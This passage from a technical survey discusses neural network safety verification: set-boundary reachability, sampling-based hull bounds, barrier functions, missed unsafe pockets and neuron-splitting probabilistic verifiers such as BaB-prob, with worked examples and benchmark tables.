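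More data allow the tester to estimate the length scale, but boundary-aware sampling makes this harder. Bect and colleagues warn that the standard estimation method may not work well when the runs concentrate in one part of the input region. A system that changes gently near the boundary may change abruptly elsewhere. Their largest test avoided the issue by drawing 4,000 random functions from a Gaussian process and using the same covariance function for the surrogate.

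Some methods have convergence proofs. *Robust Super-Level Set Estimation using Gaussian Processes* (2018) presents a lookahead rule that keeps its guarantee of eventual convergence, and recommends the rule for cases where the model's assumptions are wrong. Such a guarantee applies in the limit of infinitely many runs, so it does not bound the error after a finite number, such as 999.

The tree method of Li and colleagues bounds its error because CROWN checks each box. A surrogate has no such check, so a bad sample can produce a precise but wrong estimate.

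Fresh random runs can bound the failure probability without relying on the surrogate. For example, six failures in 1,000 new draws from $p$ would put the runway detector's failure probability between 0.22% and 1.3% with 95% confidence. Checking for failures that the surrogate missed takes more runs. By the rule for all-safe samples, it would take 6,905 runs without a failure to show with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.1% of the approaches the surrogate predicts to be safe are failures, about seven times as many runs as the whole search used.

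## Reachability analysis that concentrates on a boundary

Verifiers that bound whole sets of inputs can also save work by concentrating on a boundary, which in the literature can mean either the safety boundary or the edge of the input region. In the running example, the safety boundary is the bent line that crosses the unit square from $(0.73, 0)$ to $(0.43, 1)$, and the edge is the square's four sides. The edge is known before evaluating the network, but finding the safety boundary takes most of the work.

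### From the edge of the inputs to the edge of the outputs

For some networks, checking the edge of the input region is enough to prove the whole region safe. Liang, Ren and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* for networks that are homeomorphisms on the input region. A homeomorphism is a continuous map that sends different inputs to different outputs and has a continuous inverse. It maps the edge of the input region exactly onto the edge of the reachable set, so set-boundary analysis computes guaranteed output bounds for the edge only. If those bounds lie within the safe set, the whole region is safe.

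*Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2023) extends this to open maps. A set is open if it contains a small ball around each of its points, and an open map sends every open set to an open set. Different inputs may now share an output, and part of the input set's edge may land inside the reachable set rather than on its edge. But the edge of the reachable set still comes entirely from the edge of the input set.

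The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an input $x$ in the interior of the region produced an output $y$ on the edge of the reachable set. A small ball around $x$ also lies in the region, and the network maps this ball to an open set around $y$. All outputs close to $y$ are then reachable, so $y$ isn't on the edge.

The second step shows that if the network maps the edge of the input region into the safe set, every reachable output is safe. Suppose some reachable output were outside the safe set. A path could then run from that output to infinity without entering the safe set. Because the reachable set is bounded, the path would have to cross the set's edge. But that edge lies entirely in the safe set, which the path avoids, so no such output can exist.

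This argument fails if the safe set encloses a cavity, because an unsafe point inside the cavity has no path out that avoids the safe set. Liang and colleagues instead require the safe set to be simply connected, meaning that any closed loop inside it can shrink to a point without leaving the set. This rules out cavities when the network has two outputs, but not when it has three or more. For example, the shell between two concentric spheres is simply connected, but a ball whose surface lies in the shell still covers the unsafe centre. The slip doesn't affect ordinary safety properties, because a set defined by linear inequalities is convex and has no cavity.

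For such properties, the result also limits where unsafe inputs can be. If an unsafe area lay entirely inside the input region, the margin would have a lowest point there, where no small change to the input could make the violation worse. An open map rules this out because small changes to its input can move the output in every direction. Every unsafe area therefore reaches the edge of the region, so these networks can't contain the isolated unsafe pockets that random sampling tends to miss.

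The margin in the running example is an open map on the square, because changing $x_1$ always changes the margin. Interval bounds on the four sides give:

| Side | Bounds on the margin |
|---|---|
| left, $x_1 = 0$ | [0.43, 0.73] |
| right, $x_1 = 1$ | [−0.57, −0.27] |
| bottom, $x_2 = 0$ | [−0.27, 0.73] |
| top, $x_2 = 1$ | [−0.57, 0.43] |

Together they cover [−0.57, 0.73], the exact range over the whole square. The sides show only where the safety boundary enters and leaves the square, which isn't enough to determine how much of the square is safe. Joining these two points with a straight line would give a safe share of 0.58 instead of the true 0.64.

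### Which networks meet the condition

A network can be a homeomorphism only if it has as many outputs as inputs. Some networks are invertible by design, such as neural ODEs, whose output is the state that a learned differential equation reaches after a fixed time. For other networks, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to check that the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' partial derivatives with respect to the inputs, is never zero on the region. This check requires a differentiable network, so it doesn't work with ReLUs.

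A non-zero determinant guarantees that the network is invertible near each input, but two distant inputs can still share an output. In *Estimating the Convex Hull of the Image of a Set with Smooth Boundary*, Lew, Bonalli and colleagues (2023) give an example of a map that bends a long strip into a ring until its two ends overlap. The determinant is never zero, but the map isn't a homeomorphism. The test remains sound because a map with a non-zero determinant is an open map.

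Open maps are much easier to recognize. A network is an open map if no layer is wider than the layer before it, every weight matrix has full rank, and the activation function is continuous and strictly increasing. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU (which has a small positive slope below zero) meet the activation requirement. An image classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs can meet all three conditions if its layers narrow steadily.

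The ordinary ReLU does not qualify because it is flat below zero. Widening layers cause a separate problem, because they let a network fold its input. For example, take one input between 0 and 1 and the margin

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) + \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x) - 0.1.$$

The edge consists of the points 0 and 1, which both have a margin of 0.4, but the network is unsafe between 0.4 and 0.6. The ACAS Xu networks meet neither condition, since they use ReLUs and their first layer maps five inputs to 50 neurons.

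If only the later layers get narrower, the analysis can start there. Liang and colleagues give an example with two inputs, hidden layers of four and three neurons, and two outputs. They bound the first hidden layer in the usual way, which gives a four-dimensional box, and then pass only its eight faces through the rest of the network. The resulting bounds on the two outputs are 5% and 10% narrower than ordinary interval bounds.

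If a network is not a homeomorphism on the whole region, the verifier can also look for a part of the interior on which it is one, leave that part out, and bound everything else. The remaining set includes the edge of the omitted part, so the theorem covers the omitted part too. In one example, Liang and colleagues divide a square into 40,000 small boxes. The determinant test succeeds on 31,473 of them, but some of these touch the edge of the square and have to stay, so 9,071 boxes need bounds.

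Testing the boxes also takes time. On a somewhat larger network, the fallback left out 46% of the region. The determinant test took 10 seconds and computing the bounds took 25, compared with 47 seconds to bound the whole region, so the total time fell by about a quarter.

### How much work the edge saves

Cutting each side of a $d$-dimensional box into $n$ parts divides the whole box into $n^d$ small boxes and its boundary into $2d\,n^{d-1}$ pieces. The whole box therefore has $n/(2d)$ times as many pieces as the boundary. In a two-input example from Liang and colleagues with $n = 100$, proving safety takes 10,000 boxes or 400 boundary pieces, a factor of 25. With five inputs and ten parts per side, however, both counts are 100,000.

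The edge can still win at coarse resolutions because each face fixes one input, which leaves less room for the bounds to become loose. Liang and colleagues measured this on two systems with two inputs and two outputs, a neural ODE that traces a spiral and an ordinary network with sigmoid activations. They increased the number of parts per side until the proof succeeded:

| Parts per side | Spiral, whole region (s) | Spiral, edge (s) | Sigmoid network, whole region (s) | Sigmoid network, edge (s) |
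|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 29.9 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 32.0 | 106.1 | 6.0 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 111.7 | 159.6 | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| 4 | 235.0 | 220.8 (proved) | 23.9 | 23.0 |
| 5 | 325.3 | | 37.2 | 28.5 (proved) |
| 6 | 477.5 | | 54.5 | |
| 7 | 671.3 (proved) | | 73.9 | |
| 8 | | | 95.5 (proved) | |
| Total | 1,856 | 516 | 306 | 86 |

When each side of the region is divided into three or fewer parts, analyzing the edge takes longer than analyzing the whole region. Analyzing the edge still saves 72% of the total time on both systems because it succeeds at a coarser resolution. The whole-region method used here cuts the region into equal boxes and starts over after each failure. A modern verifier that uses branch and bound would keep the boxes it had already proved safe, so the advantage over it is probably smaller.

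The largest homeomorphism test was a neural ODE for a controlled pole on a cart, with 12 inputs. Bounding the whole region in one piece failed, while bounding its 24 faces succeeded in just over two hours. Halving every input once would have produced 4,096 boxes, but Liang and colleagues don't report whether splitting only a few inputs would have been enough.

The experiments on open maps used networks with random weights and compared the widths of the output bounds. On average, using the edge made interval bounds 6% to 11% narrower. With DeepZ, a verifier that tracks some of the dependencies between neurons, the reduction was 2% to 23%. The paper's text gives 25% to 40% for DeepZ, but its tables contradict this. With Verisig 2.0, which approximates the network by polynomials, the bounds became 24% to 81% narrower, but the edge version took longer in three of the six tests.

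The tables for intervals and DeepZ omit running times, which makes the gain hard to judge. A box with 50 inputs has 100 faces, so the edge version takes far more computation than a single pass over the whole box. Cutting the whole box into 100 parts might narrow the bounds just as much. The experiments also don't show how often trained networks have the required shape.

### Reachable sets from samples on the edge

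Samples can replace the bounds on the edge if a statistical or geometric argument covers the gaps between the samples. In *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021) draw random inputs, evaluate the network, take the convex hull of the outputs (the smallest convex set that contains them) and enlarge it by a distance $\epsilon$ in every direction. Taking the hull loses no precision when a property requires linear inequalities to all hold, because the safe set is then convex, and a convex set contains the outputs exactly when it contains their hull. The rocket lander's rule that either the engine angle or the side thrust must be negative gives a safe set that isn't convex, so the hull can cause false alarms.

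If the output edge comes from the input edge and the network's slope is at most $L$, the enlarged hull contains the whole reachable set with a probability of at least

$$1 - N(1 - \Lambda)^M.$$

Here $M$ is the number of samples, $N$ is the number of balls of radius $\epsilon/(2L)$ needed to cover the edge, and $\Lambda$ is the smallest probability that one sample lands within $\epsilon/(2L)$ of a given edge point. The formula adds up each ball's chance of containing no sample. If every ball contains a sample, every edge input is within $\epsilon/L$ of a sample, so every edge output is within $\epsilon$ of a sampled output. Only the edge has to be covered, which takes fewer balls than covering the whole region.

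This bound is cautious, because it treats a sample at distance $\delta$ as if its output could fall short of the hull by the full $L\delta$. The 2023 paper by Lew and colleagues improves it to

$$\text{error} \le \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{L}{r} + H\right)\delta^2$$

if every edge input has a sample on the edge within $\delta$. The error is the greatest distance between the true hull and the hull of the sampled outputs. The constant $H$ limits how quickly the network's slopes change, and $r$ is the radius of a ball that can roll along the edge of the input region on both sides. The theorem also requires that small changes to the input can move the output in every direction.

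The square arises because, at an extreme output (one on the edge of the hull), moving a short distance $\delta$ along the input edge moves the output almost parallel to the hull's surface. The new output may be some way from the extreme one, but it is only slightly further inside the hull. For example, if 100 samples are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, some points on the circle are 0.031 from the nearest sample, but the polygon through the samples falls short of the circle by at most 0.0005.

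With random samples on the same circle, the linear bound requires about 8,400 samples to guarantee an error of at most 0.01 with 99.9% confidence, while the quadratic bound requires about 470. Lew and colleagues checked both bounds against repeated trials and found the quadratic one quite sharp for a circle but more conservative for an elongated ellipse. In a planning problem for a spacecraft with uncertain mass and an unknown constant force, their quadratic bound guaranteed the required precision with 100 samples, while the linear bound would have needed 3,300. Planning the trajectory on a laptop took about 0.2 seconds with 100 samples and would have taken over 25 seconds with 3,300.

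Both numbers in the planning problem are for samples on the edge, so they don't show what the edge gains over the interior. The cleanest comparison comes from the special case in which the network returns its input unchanged and the region is convex. Prochno, Schütt and colleagues (2024), in *Random approximation of convex bodies in Hausdorff metric*, collect the known rates. For $n$ uniform samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, the error falls as follows:

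| Region | Samples on the edge | Samples throughout the region |
|---|---|---|
| smooth edge | $n^{-2/(d-1)}$ | $n^{-2/(d+1)}$ |
| edge with corners | $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ | $n^{-1/d}$ |

With five inputs and a million samples, sampling only the edge gives an error of about 0.001 if the edge is smooth, compared with about 0.01 for sampling the whole set. If the edge has corners, the errors are about 0.03 and 0.06. With twenty inputs, sampling only the edge has almost no advantage in either case. The exponents for corners are the same as those for finding a safety boundary with kinks.

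Quadratic error bounds also hold for dynamical systems under suitable smoothness conditions. *Convex Hulls of Reachable Sets* (2023) proves that the convex hull of such a system's reachable states has a smooth boundary, and uses this to derive tighter error bounds than the linear one.

Corners are a problem for neural network verification because the input region is usually a box. Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, proves that hulls of uniform samples are, in a certain sense, most accurate for smooth regions and least accurate for flat-sided ones. Lew and colleagues enclose a region with corners in a smooth one, which is safe but adds inputs that can't occur. For example, the smallest ball around a cube with five inputs has about nine times its volume. A region with slightly rounded corners adds less volume, but its $r$ is small, which makes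 the error bound larger.

ReLU networks have kinks, so they have no finite $H$ and the quadratic bound doesn't apply. The linear bound applies if the boundary of the output set comes from the boundary of the input set, but it still needs a guaranteed limit $L$ on the slope. If the assumed $L$ is too small, the enlarged hull can miss reachable outputs without warning.

### Refining near the safety boundary with bounds alone

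Most networks in this field use ReLUs and widen after the input, so a verifier has to search the inside of the input region. Guaranteed output bounds can direct this search without samples. In 2018, Xiang, Tran and Johnson described specification-guided verification, which bisects an input box only while its output bounds overlap the unsafe set. This rule is now standard in branch and bound, and it concentrates the cuts around the safety boundary.

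Bounds can also determine where to cut. Suppose CROWN returns a linear lower bound on the margin in a box, $g(x) \ge w \cdot x + b$. An unsafe input must make this lower bound negative, so its $i$-th coordinate satisfies

$$w_i x_i < -b - \sum_{j \ne i} \min(w_j x_j),$$

where each minimum runs over the box. Everything in the box that violates this inequality is safe, and the verifier can cut it off. The upper bound identifies an unsafe part in the same way. This kind of input refinement takes a few multiplications per input once CROWN has run.

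On the full unit square, the lower bound is $0.73 - x_1 - 0.3\,x_2$, so unsafe inputs must have $x_1 > 0.43$. With the slope $\alpha = 0$, the upper bound is $0.73 - x_1$, so every input with $x_1 > 0.73$ is unsafe. One bound computation on the square therefore reduces the undecided part to the strip between $x_1 = 0.43$ and $x_1 = 0.73$, which is the narrowest vertical strip that contains the whole safety boundary. This leaves a gap of 0.30. The three equal-height strips in the first section left a gap of 0.40, and the regression tree's cut in one of them reduced it only to 0.34.

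The next step, which halves the remaining strip at $x_2 = 0.5$ and refines both halves, is just as effective. It leaves the boxes $[0.68, 0.73] \times [0, 0.5]$ and $[0.43, 0.68] \times [0.5, 1]$, with a total area of 0.15, after three bound computations and no samples.

Refinement works less well on real networks. Even in this example, CROWN's default slope gives a gap of 0.50 on the first pass, because its upper bound proves only the inputs beyond $x_1 = 0.93$ unsafe. If both bounds were looser by 0.5, refinement would remove nothing. Margins from samples don't get looser with depth, as bounds do, so they can still indicate where the boundary runs when the bounds over a large box are useless.

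Samples also help explain why a box is undecided. If they include both safe and unsafe inputs, the verifier has to split the box. If a few hundred samples are all safe with large margins, loose bounds are the more likely cause, and it may be better to search for tighter slopes before splitting. A few samples from anywhere in the box, not just near the boundary, are usually enough for this decision unless safe or unsafe inputs are rare.

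Boundary-aware samples could help the verifier choose a better position for the cut when refinement fails. Even then, the parts on either side of a well-placed cut may also have loose bounds, and the verifier may have to split them several more times. Li and colleagues' ablation doesn't establish how much this would help, because none of its versions uses bounds to place cuts. A useful test would run input refinement first and fit the tree only to the boxes that refinement fails to shrink.

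### Barrier functions for controllers

A controller makes one decision after another, so proving it safe means showing that the system never enters a dangerous state. A barrier function $b$ does this with a check on a boundary. It assigns a number to every state, and the states where $b(x) \ge 0$ form the certified set. All starting states must lie in this set and all dangerous states outside it. If the system moves according to $\dot x = F(x)$, where $F$ includes the controller's actions, the remaining condition is

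$$\nabla b(x) \cdot F(x) > 0 \quad\text{wherever}\quad b(x) = 0.$$

The left-hand side is the rate at which $b$ changes along the system's path. A continuous path can't leave the certified set, because it would have to cross the zero level of $b$ from positive to negative, and $b$ is rising there. The condition doesn't have to hold in the interior, where $b$ can safely fall as long as it stops falling before it reaches zero.

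The running example's margin $b$ can serve as a barrier function. Suppose the state $(x_1, x_2)$ moves at the rates $0.5 - x_1$ and $0.6 - x_2$, so that it drifts towards $(0.5, 0.6)$ and can't leave the square. Below the fold, the zero level is $x_1 = 0.73$, and $b$ rises there at a rate of 0.23. Above the fold, $b$ changes at a rate of $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 - 0.8$, which equals 0.13 on the zero level, where $x_1 + 0.5\,x_2 = 0.93$. These two calculations prove the certified set safe for all time. At $(0.2, 0.5)$, $b$ falls at a rate of 0.35, so a method that required $b$ to rise everywhere would reject a valid certificate.

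When $b$ is a ReLU network, its gradient is constant within each on-off pattern, so a verifier can check the zero level one flat piece at a time. If the condition holds for the gradients on both sides of a fold, it also holds at the fold. A network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 100 ReLUs can have up to 5,051 patterns, but a zero level close to a straight line crosses only about 100 of them. SEEV, a 2024 framework for ReLU barrier functions, uses this structure and trains the network so that its zero level crosses fewer patterns.

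A verifier can find the pieces by starting on one of them and following the zero level across the folds to its neighbours. It can find a starting point by bisecting between a state where $b$ is positive and one where $b$ is negative. If the zero level consists of separate parts, each needs its own starting point. A missed part could be the edge of a hole in the certified set through which the system escapes. Sampling can find more starting points, but only bounds over the rest of the state space can prove that no part was missed.

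The argument also depends on continuous time. A digital controller updates its action at intervals, and in a model that moves in discrete steps, $b$ can go from positive to negative without ever equalling zero. If no step is longer than $s$ and the slope of $b$ is at most $K$, one step can lower $b$ by at most $Ks$. The verifier then has to check the whole band where $b$ is between 0 and $Ks$. For large steps, the band may cover most of the certified set.

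### When checking a boundary is enough

For yes/no questions, these theorems replace a check of the whole region with a check of its edge or of a barrier's zero level. Each theorem requires a condition that the verifier must establish first, such as that the map is open or that time is continuous. If the condition fails, an unsafe system can pass the restricted check, as in the example of the folded one-input network.

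The safe share of a region can't be computed from the region's edge in the same way. Knowing the complete safety boundary would be enough, because the margin can't change sign without crossing zero, so one evaluation in each area between the boundary's pieces would determine whether that area is safe. But following one stretch of the boundary doesn't reveal whether there are others. An algorithm has to rule them out in the rest of the region, which it does with sound bounds on the large boxes away from the boundary. Concentrating samples on the stretches already found is only a heuristic for placing cuts.

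## Missed unsafe regions and the effect of many inputs

Samples near a known stretch of the safety boundary don't help find an unsafe pocket somewhere else. If a pocket fills 0.1% of a region, 1,000 uniform samples all miss it with probability $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, and 100 samples all miss it with probability 0.90. Li and colleagues use these two sample sizes in their ACAS Xu experiments. Reducing the probability of missing the pocket to 1% takes about 4,600 samples.

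The elimination step can even discard a sample that lands in an unsafe pocket. Suppose the safe area in the running example contained a small pocket with a margin of −0.2. In a batch of 100 uniform draws, about 40 have a margin closer to zero, so a draw from the pocket ranks about 40th and almost never survives. The tree then contains no trace of the pocket, although the algorithm has evaluated an input inside it. Keeping every unsafe draw from a mostly safe area would avoid this loss without extra evaluations.

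Pockets are easier to find if the margin falls gradually around them. A round pocket that covers 0.1% of the unit square has a radius of 0.018. If the margin falls from 0.5 to zero at the pocket's edge with a slope of 10, the drop begins 0.05 outside that edge, and the area with a visibly lower margin covers 1.4% of the square. The chance that 100 samples all miss this larger area is 0.23. A method that records only whether each sample is safe or unsafe cannot detect the drop around the pocket.

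### What happens after a miss

If samples miss an unsafe pocket, a sound verifier still leaves the box containing it undecided, so the miss only makes verification take longer. Suppose the first tree cuts the region into 32 equal leaves and the pocket lies inside one of them, filling 3.2% of that leaf. The bounds lead the tree method back to the leaf even though no sample has hit the pocket, and the probability that 100 new samples there all miss it is only 0.04.

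A statistical test with 1,379 uniform samples misses the pocket a quarter of the time. When it does, it accepts the box, which its 0.5% tolerance permits, and the algorithm never checks the box again.

A search guided by a surrogate may also stop looking there, but without any stated limit on what it has missed.

### Reserving samples for exploration

A simple protection is to draw a fixed share of the samples uniformly over the whole region, whatever the earlier results were. The price is a coarser picture of the known boundary. With $n$ samples along the boundary and $d$ inputs, their spacing is proportional to $n^{-1/(d-1)}$. For a budget of 10,000 samples, this gives:

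| Share for exploration | Chance of missing a 0.1% pocket | Increase in spacing, 2 inputs | Increase in spacing, 5 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37% | 11% | 3% |
| 30% | 5% | 43% | 9% |
| 50% | 0.7% | 100% | 19% |

With five inputs, using half of the budget for exploration widens the spacing between samples along the boundary by only 19% and lowers the chance of missing the pocket to below 1%. As the number of inputs grows, exploration loses less resolution, because extra samples along the boundary would have improved it very little.

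The exploratory samples can be placed on an even grid instead of at random. A grid of about 5,000 points is certain to hit a cube-shaped pocket of this size if the cube's sides are parallel to the grid, but a thin sliver with the same volume could lie between the points and be missed.

The basic form of Li and colleagues' algorithm draws half of each batch uniformly, but the elimination step discards these samples as readily as the others, so no fixed share of them is guaranteed to remain. The tree method can do without that guarantee because CROWN checks every leaf, but a surrogate-based search needs it.

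### Counting the pieces of a boundary

*Finding the Homology of Decision Boundaries with Active Learning* (Li, Dasarathy and colleagues, 2020) studies how many labels an algorithm needs to recover the topology of a boundary. Topology means the features that stretching and bending don't change, such as the number of separate pieces and the number of loops. An algorithm that recovers the topology correctly has found every piece.

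Their method starts with a pool of unlabeled inputs and links any two that are close together. It labels inputs at random until a chain of links connects two inputs with different labels. Then it labels the input in the middle of the shortest such chain, and repeats this step until it finds two linked inputs with different labels. It removes the link between them and looks for the next chain. Once no chain connects inputs with different labels, it goes back to random labeling.

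The middle phase is bisection, and it stays on the parts of the boundary that known chains cross. The random phase has to find the other pieces. The theorem on the number of labels therefore has a separate term for it:

$$\frac{\ln\left(1/[\beta(1-\sqrt{1-\delta})]\right)}{\ln(1/(1-\beta))}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of the pool in the smallest connected group of inputs with the same label, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. With $\delta = 0.1$, the term is about 750 labels if the smallest group contains 1% of the pool and about 9,900 if it contains 0.1%. The algorithm can detect separate pieces, but it finds small ones no faster than uniform sampling does.

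A second term, for the bisection, allows up to $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 1$ labels for each input next to the boundary, where $n$ is the pool size. For a pool of 2,000, that is 12 labels each, so the theorem guarantees fewer labels than labeling the whole pool needs only if fewer than 167 inputs are next to the boundary.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The boundary is smooth and doesn't come too close to itself. A number $\tau$ measures this; for a circle, it is the radius.
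- The zone where both labels can occur extends less than about $0.17\,\tau$ from the boundary. A network gives each input one fixed label, so this holds.
- Both classes have enough probability close to every point of the boundary.

A ReLU network breaks the first assumption, because $\tau$ is zero at a sharp fold. Even for smooth boundaries, the pool must be very dense. For a circle of radius 0.1 in the unit square, the theorem requires roughly 300,000 inputs at 90% confidence. For a sphere of the same radius in a five-dimensional input space, it requires more than $10^{11}$. The algorithm has to generate and link all of these inputs, though it doesn't have to label them all. Even labeling the whole pool won't reveal a pocket that contains none of its inputs, and a pool of 2,000 random inputs has a 14% chance of missing a pocket that fills 0.1% of the input space.

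In an experiment with 2,000 inputs and a boundary made of two separate loops, the active method recovered the topology of the full data set after labeling half the inputs. Random labeling recovered it more slowly. The experiment didn't vary the size of the loops, and one scale setting was chosen using full knowledge of the boundary. Active labeling also did better early on with banknote data and two image data sets, but its advantage faded as the number of labels grew. Those tests used the topology computed from the fully labeled pool as the reference, which could itself have missed a piece of the boundary.

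### Why boxes fail with many inputs

Most of the verification tests so far used networks with two to nine inputs. Tracing a boundary is easiest with two inputs, where the boundary is a curve. *Epsilon-Neighborhood Decision-Boundary Governed Estimation (EDGE) of 2D Black Box Classifier Functions* (2025) encloses this curve between two sets of samples, one on each side and both within a chosen distance $\varepsilon$ of it. By contrast, a handwritten digit from the MNIST data set has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and a small colour image from CIFAR-10 has 3,072.

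When a network has many inputs, an unsafe pocket can be wide and still fill very little of the region's volume. A pocket half as wide as the region in every direction fills 3% of a region with five inputs and about a millionth of one with twenty. With 784 inputs it fills $10^{-236}$ of the region, so uniform sampling will in practice never find it.

With many inputs, selecting samples for their closeness to the boundary also stops being useful. If a network has five inputs and its safe region is a ball, about 5% of the ball's volume lies in the outer 1% of its radius. With 784 inputs, that share is 99.96%, so almost every safe input is near the boundary.

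Cutting boxes along single inputs hardly tightens the bounds. If all weights have the same size, halving the range of one pixel out of 784 narrows the first-layer intervals by 0.06%. Splitting every box in half along each of twenty pixels produces about a million boxes, and their first-layer intervals are still almost 99% as wide as before.

A tree fitted to samples can also split on a pixel that separates safe from unsafe samples only by chance. With five safe and five unsafe samples, a pixel that has no effect on the output separates the two groups perfectly with probability $2/252$. Among 784 such pixels, about six will do so, and the fitting procedure cannot distinguish them from a pixel that does affect the output.

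### Splitting on neurons

*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead, with one case for each state of the chosen ReLU. A first-layer neuron can depend on all 784 pixels, so one split can constrain them all jointly.

The method checks whether the probability of safe behaviour is at least a threshold, 0.95 in the experiments. For each case, it computes linear lower and upper bounds on the margin and on the inputs to the ReLUs. The lower limit for a case is the probability that the lower bound on the margin is positive and the on-off conditions are certain to hold. The upper limit is the probability that the upper bound on the margin is positive and the conditions could hold. The algorithm adds up the limits for all cases, then splits the case with the largest difference between its upper and lower limits.

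In the running example, CROWN's lower bound is positive on 0.58 of the square, as in the PREMAP calculation, and its default upper bound is positive on 0.68, so the safe share is between 0.58 and 0.68 before any split. Splitting on the second ReLU makes the margin linear in both cases and gives the exact share, 0.64. For any ReLU network, the limits on the safe share become exact once every ReLU has a fixed state, so the algorithm always finishes, though possibly after an exponential number of splits.

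Wang and Tsiotras propose two ways to choose which neuron to split. The ordered version works through the layers from the front, because the input to a neuron is an exact linear function once the earlier ReLUs have fixed states. The second version estimates how much each split would improve the bound on the margin, and skips neurons whose state remains too uncertain. The ordered version usually needs fewer splits on fully connected networks, but the second needs up to a hundred times fewer on convolutional networks.

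The tests included benchmarks from the 2025 VNN-COMP, an annual competition for neural network verifiers. The table shows the share of problems each method decided within two minutes. "Input splits" is Boetius and colleagues' solver, and "no splits" is PROVEN, an earlier method that computes linear bounds once.

| Benchmark | Inputs | No splits | Input splits | BaB-prob, ordered | BaB-prob, estimated gain |
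|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control tasks (cersyve) | 2–5 | 0% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| linearizenn | 4 | 20% | 100% | 95% | 82% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 10% | 92% | 48% | 48% |
| safenlp | 30 | 35% | 42% | 99% | 100% |
| collins_rul | 400–800 | 92% | 94% | 95% | 97% |
| relusplitter, MNIST | 784 | 19% | 19% | 100% | 96% |
| cora | 784–3,072 | 19% | 17% | 59% | 34% |
| relusplitter, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 77% | 47% | 80% | 93% |
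| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 49% | 7% | 52% | 57% |

Input splitting is still clearly better than neuron splitting on ACAS Xu, where one cut of an input can fix the state of many ReLUs. It is also better on linearizenn, but not on the control tasks, so the number of inputs isn't the only factor. On the benchmark with 30 inputs, neuron splitting is already much better.

I would expect part of that lead to come from something other than the neurons.

 

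The input-splitting solver counts a box only when the whole box is safe or unsafe, while PROVEN and BaB-prob also count the decided part of an undecided piece. On CIFAR-100, this lets PROVEN decide 49% of the problems without splitting, compared with 7% for input splitting and 57% for the better version of BaB-prob. Testing a solver that splits inputs but also counts the decided parts of undecided pieces would show how much the choice of split contributes to these differences. The experiments also processed only four or eight pieces at a time on most problems, which may have held back input splitting because it relies on bounding many boxes in parallel.

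Larger networks remain difficult. On MNIST, the ordered version decided every problem for a fully connected network with six hidden layers of 256 neurons, but only 57% of problems for one with ten layers of 1,024. The noise was also very small, and for MNIST 99.7% of it lay within a ball of radius 0.02. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.0007 per pixel, less than a fifth of one grey level.

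### How firm the BaB-prob certificates are

Wang and Tsiotras prove that their method is sound, but the proof assumes exact probabilities. As with ProbStar's sets, these have no simple formula, so the experiments estimate each one from $N = 100{,}000$ random samples. If the estimated lower limit $\hat P$ exceeds the threshold $\eta$, the chance that the true limit falls short of it is at most

$$\exp\left(-\frac{N(\hat P - \eta)^2}{2V + \frac{2}{3}(\hat P - \eta)}\right),$$

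where $V$ is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the lower limits $p$ of all the cases. With a single case and a threshold of 0.95, an estimate of 0.96 makes an error practically impossible. An estimate of 0.951 gives a confidence of only about 66%, and the algorithm has to continue.

More than 99.5% of the certificates reached a confidence above 99.99%. The formula applies to one check, but the algorithm checks after every round of splits and stops at the first success, so the true risk of error may be somewhat higher. The formula also uses estimated values in $V$. The certificates are therefore statistical, like those from uniform sampling, although the bounds behind them are sound.

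### A different boundary in the search tree

Neuron splits produce a tree of subproblems. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the verdict boundary as the depth on each path of this tree at which the verifier first proves the subproblem safe. This boundary separates solved from unsolved subproblems rather than safe from unsafe inputs.

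Ordinary branch and bound computes bounds at every depth until the lower bound on the margin reaches zero. This bound nearly always rises with depth, so a search can skip levels. If the bound is −0.6 at the root and −0.4 at depth 4, linear extrapolation gives zero at depth 12. The algorithm jumps there, corrects its estimate and finishes by bisection. Where the bound doesn't rise steadily, the search may take longer, but the verdict is still sound.

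On 500 MNIST and CIFAR-10 problems, this took 17% to 29% less time on average than the verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, depending on the network. In the worst case, it took 17% longer. A simpler version that doubles its step size saved only about 4% on most networks.

### Sampling near the boundary of image classifiers

Researchers sample near the decision boundaries of image classifiers mostly to study or test them. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) started from 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images. For each image, they searched for the smallest change that alters the classification, then for the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They then drew 100 random directions from the space these changes span and located the boundary along each by binary search.

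The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly with each added direction, so the boundary is close to an image throughout a large space, not just in a few isolated directions. For the normally trained network, the changes to the image were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered images, moved the boundary farther away and made it flatter.

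All of these distances are upper bounds. The search for the smallest change may miss a smaller one, and a binary search along a line may find a crossing that isn't the first. The distances that *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* derives from adversarial examples have the same limitation. Fifty directions are also less than 2% of the 3,072 that a CIFAR-10 image has.

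Another approach reduces the number of inputs by searching the codes from which a generative model produces images. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026) mix the codes of images and use binary search to approach a classifier's boundary. This exposed more faults than changing the codes randomly, and the images were more varied and more often valid. *BOOD* (2025) generates images from features near the boundary to train a classifier to recognize unfamiliar inputs. Each misclassified image is definitely a counterexample, but neither method proves anything about images it didn't generate.

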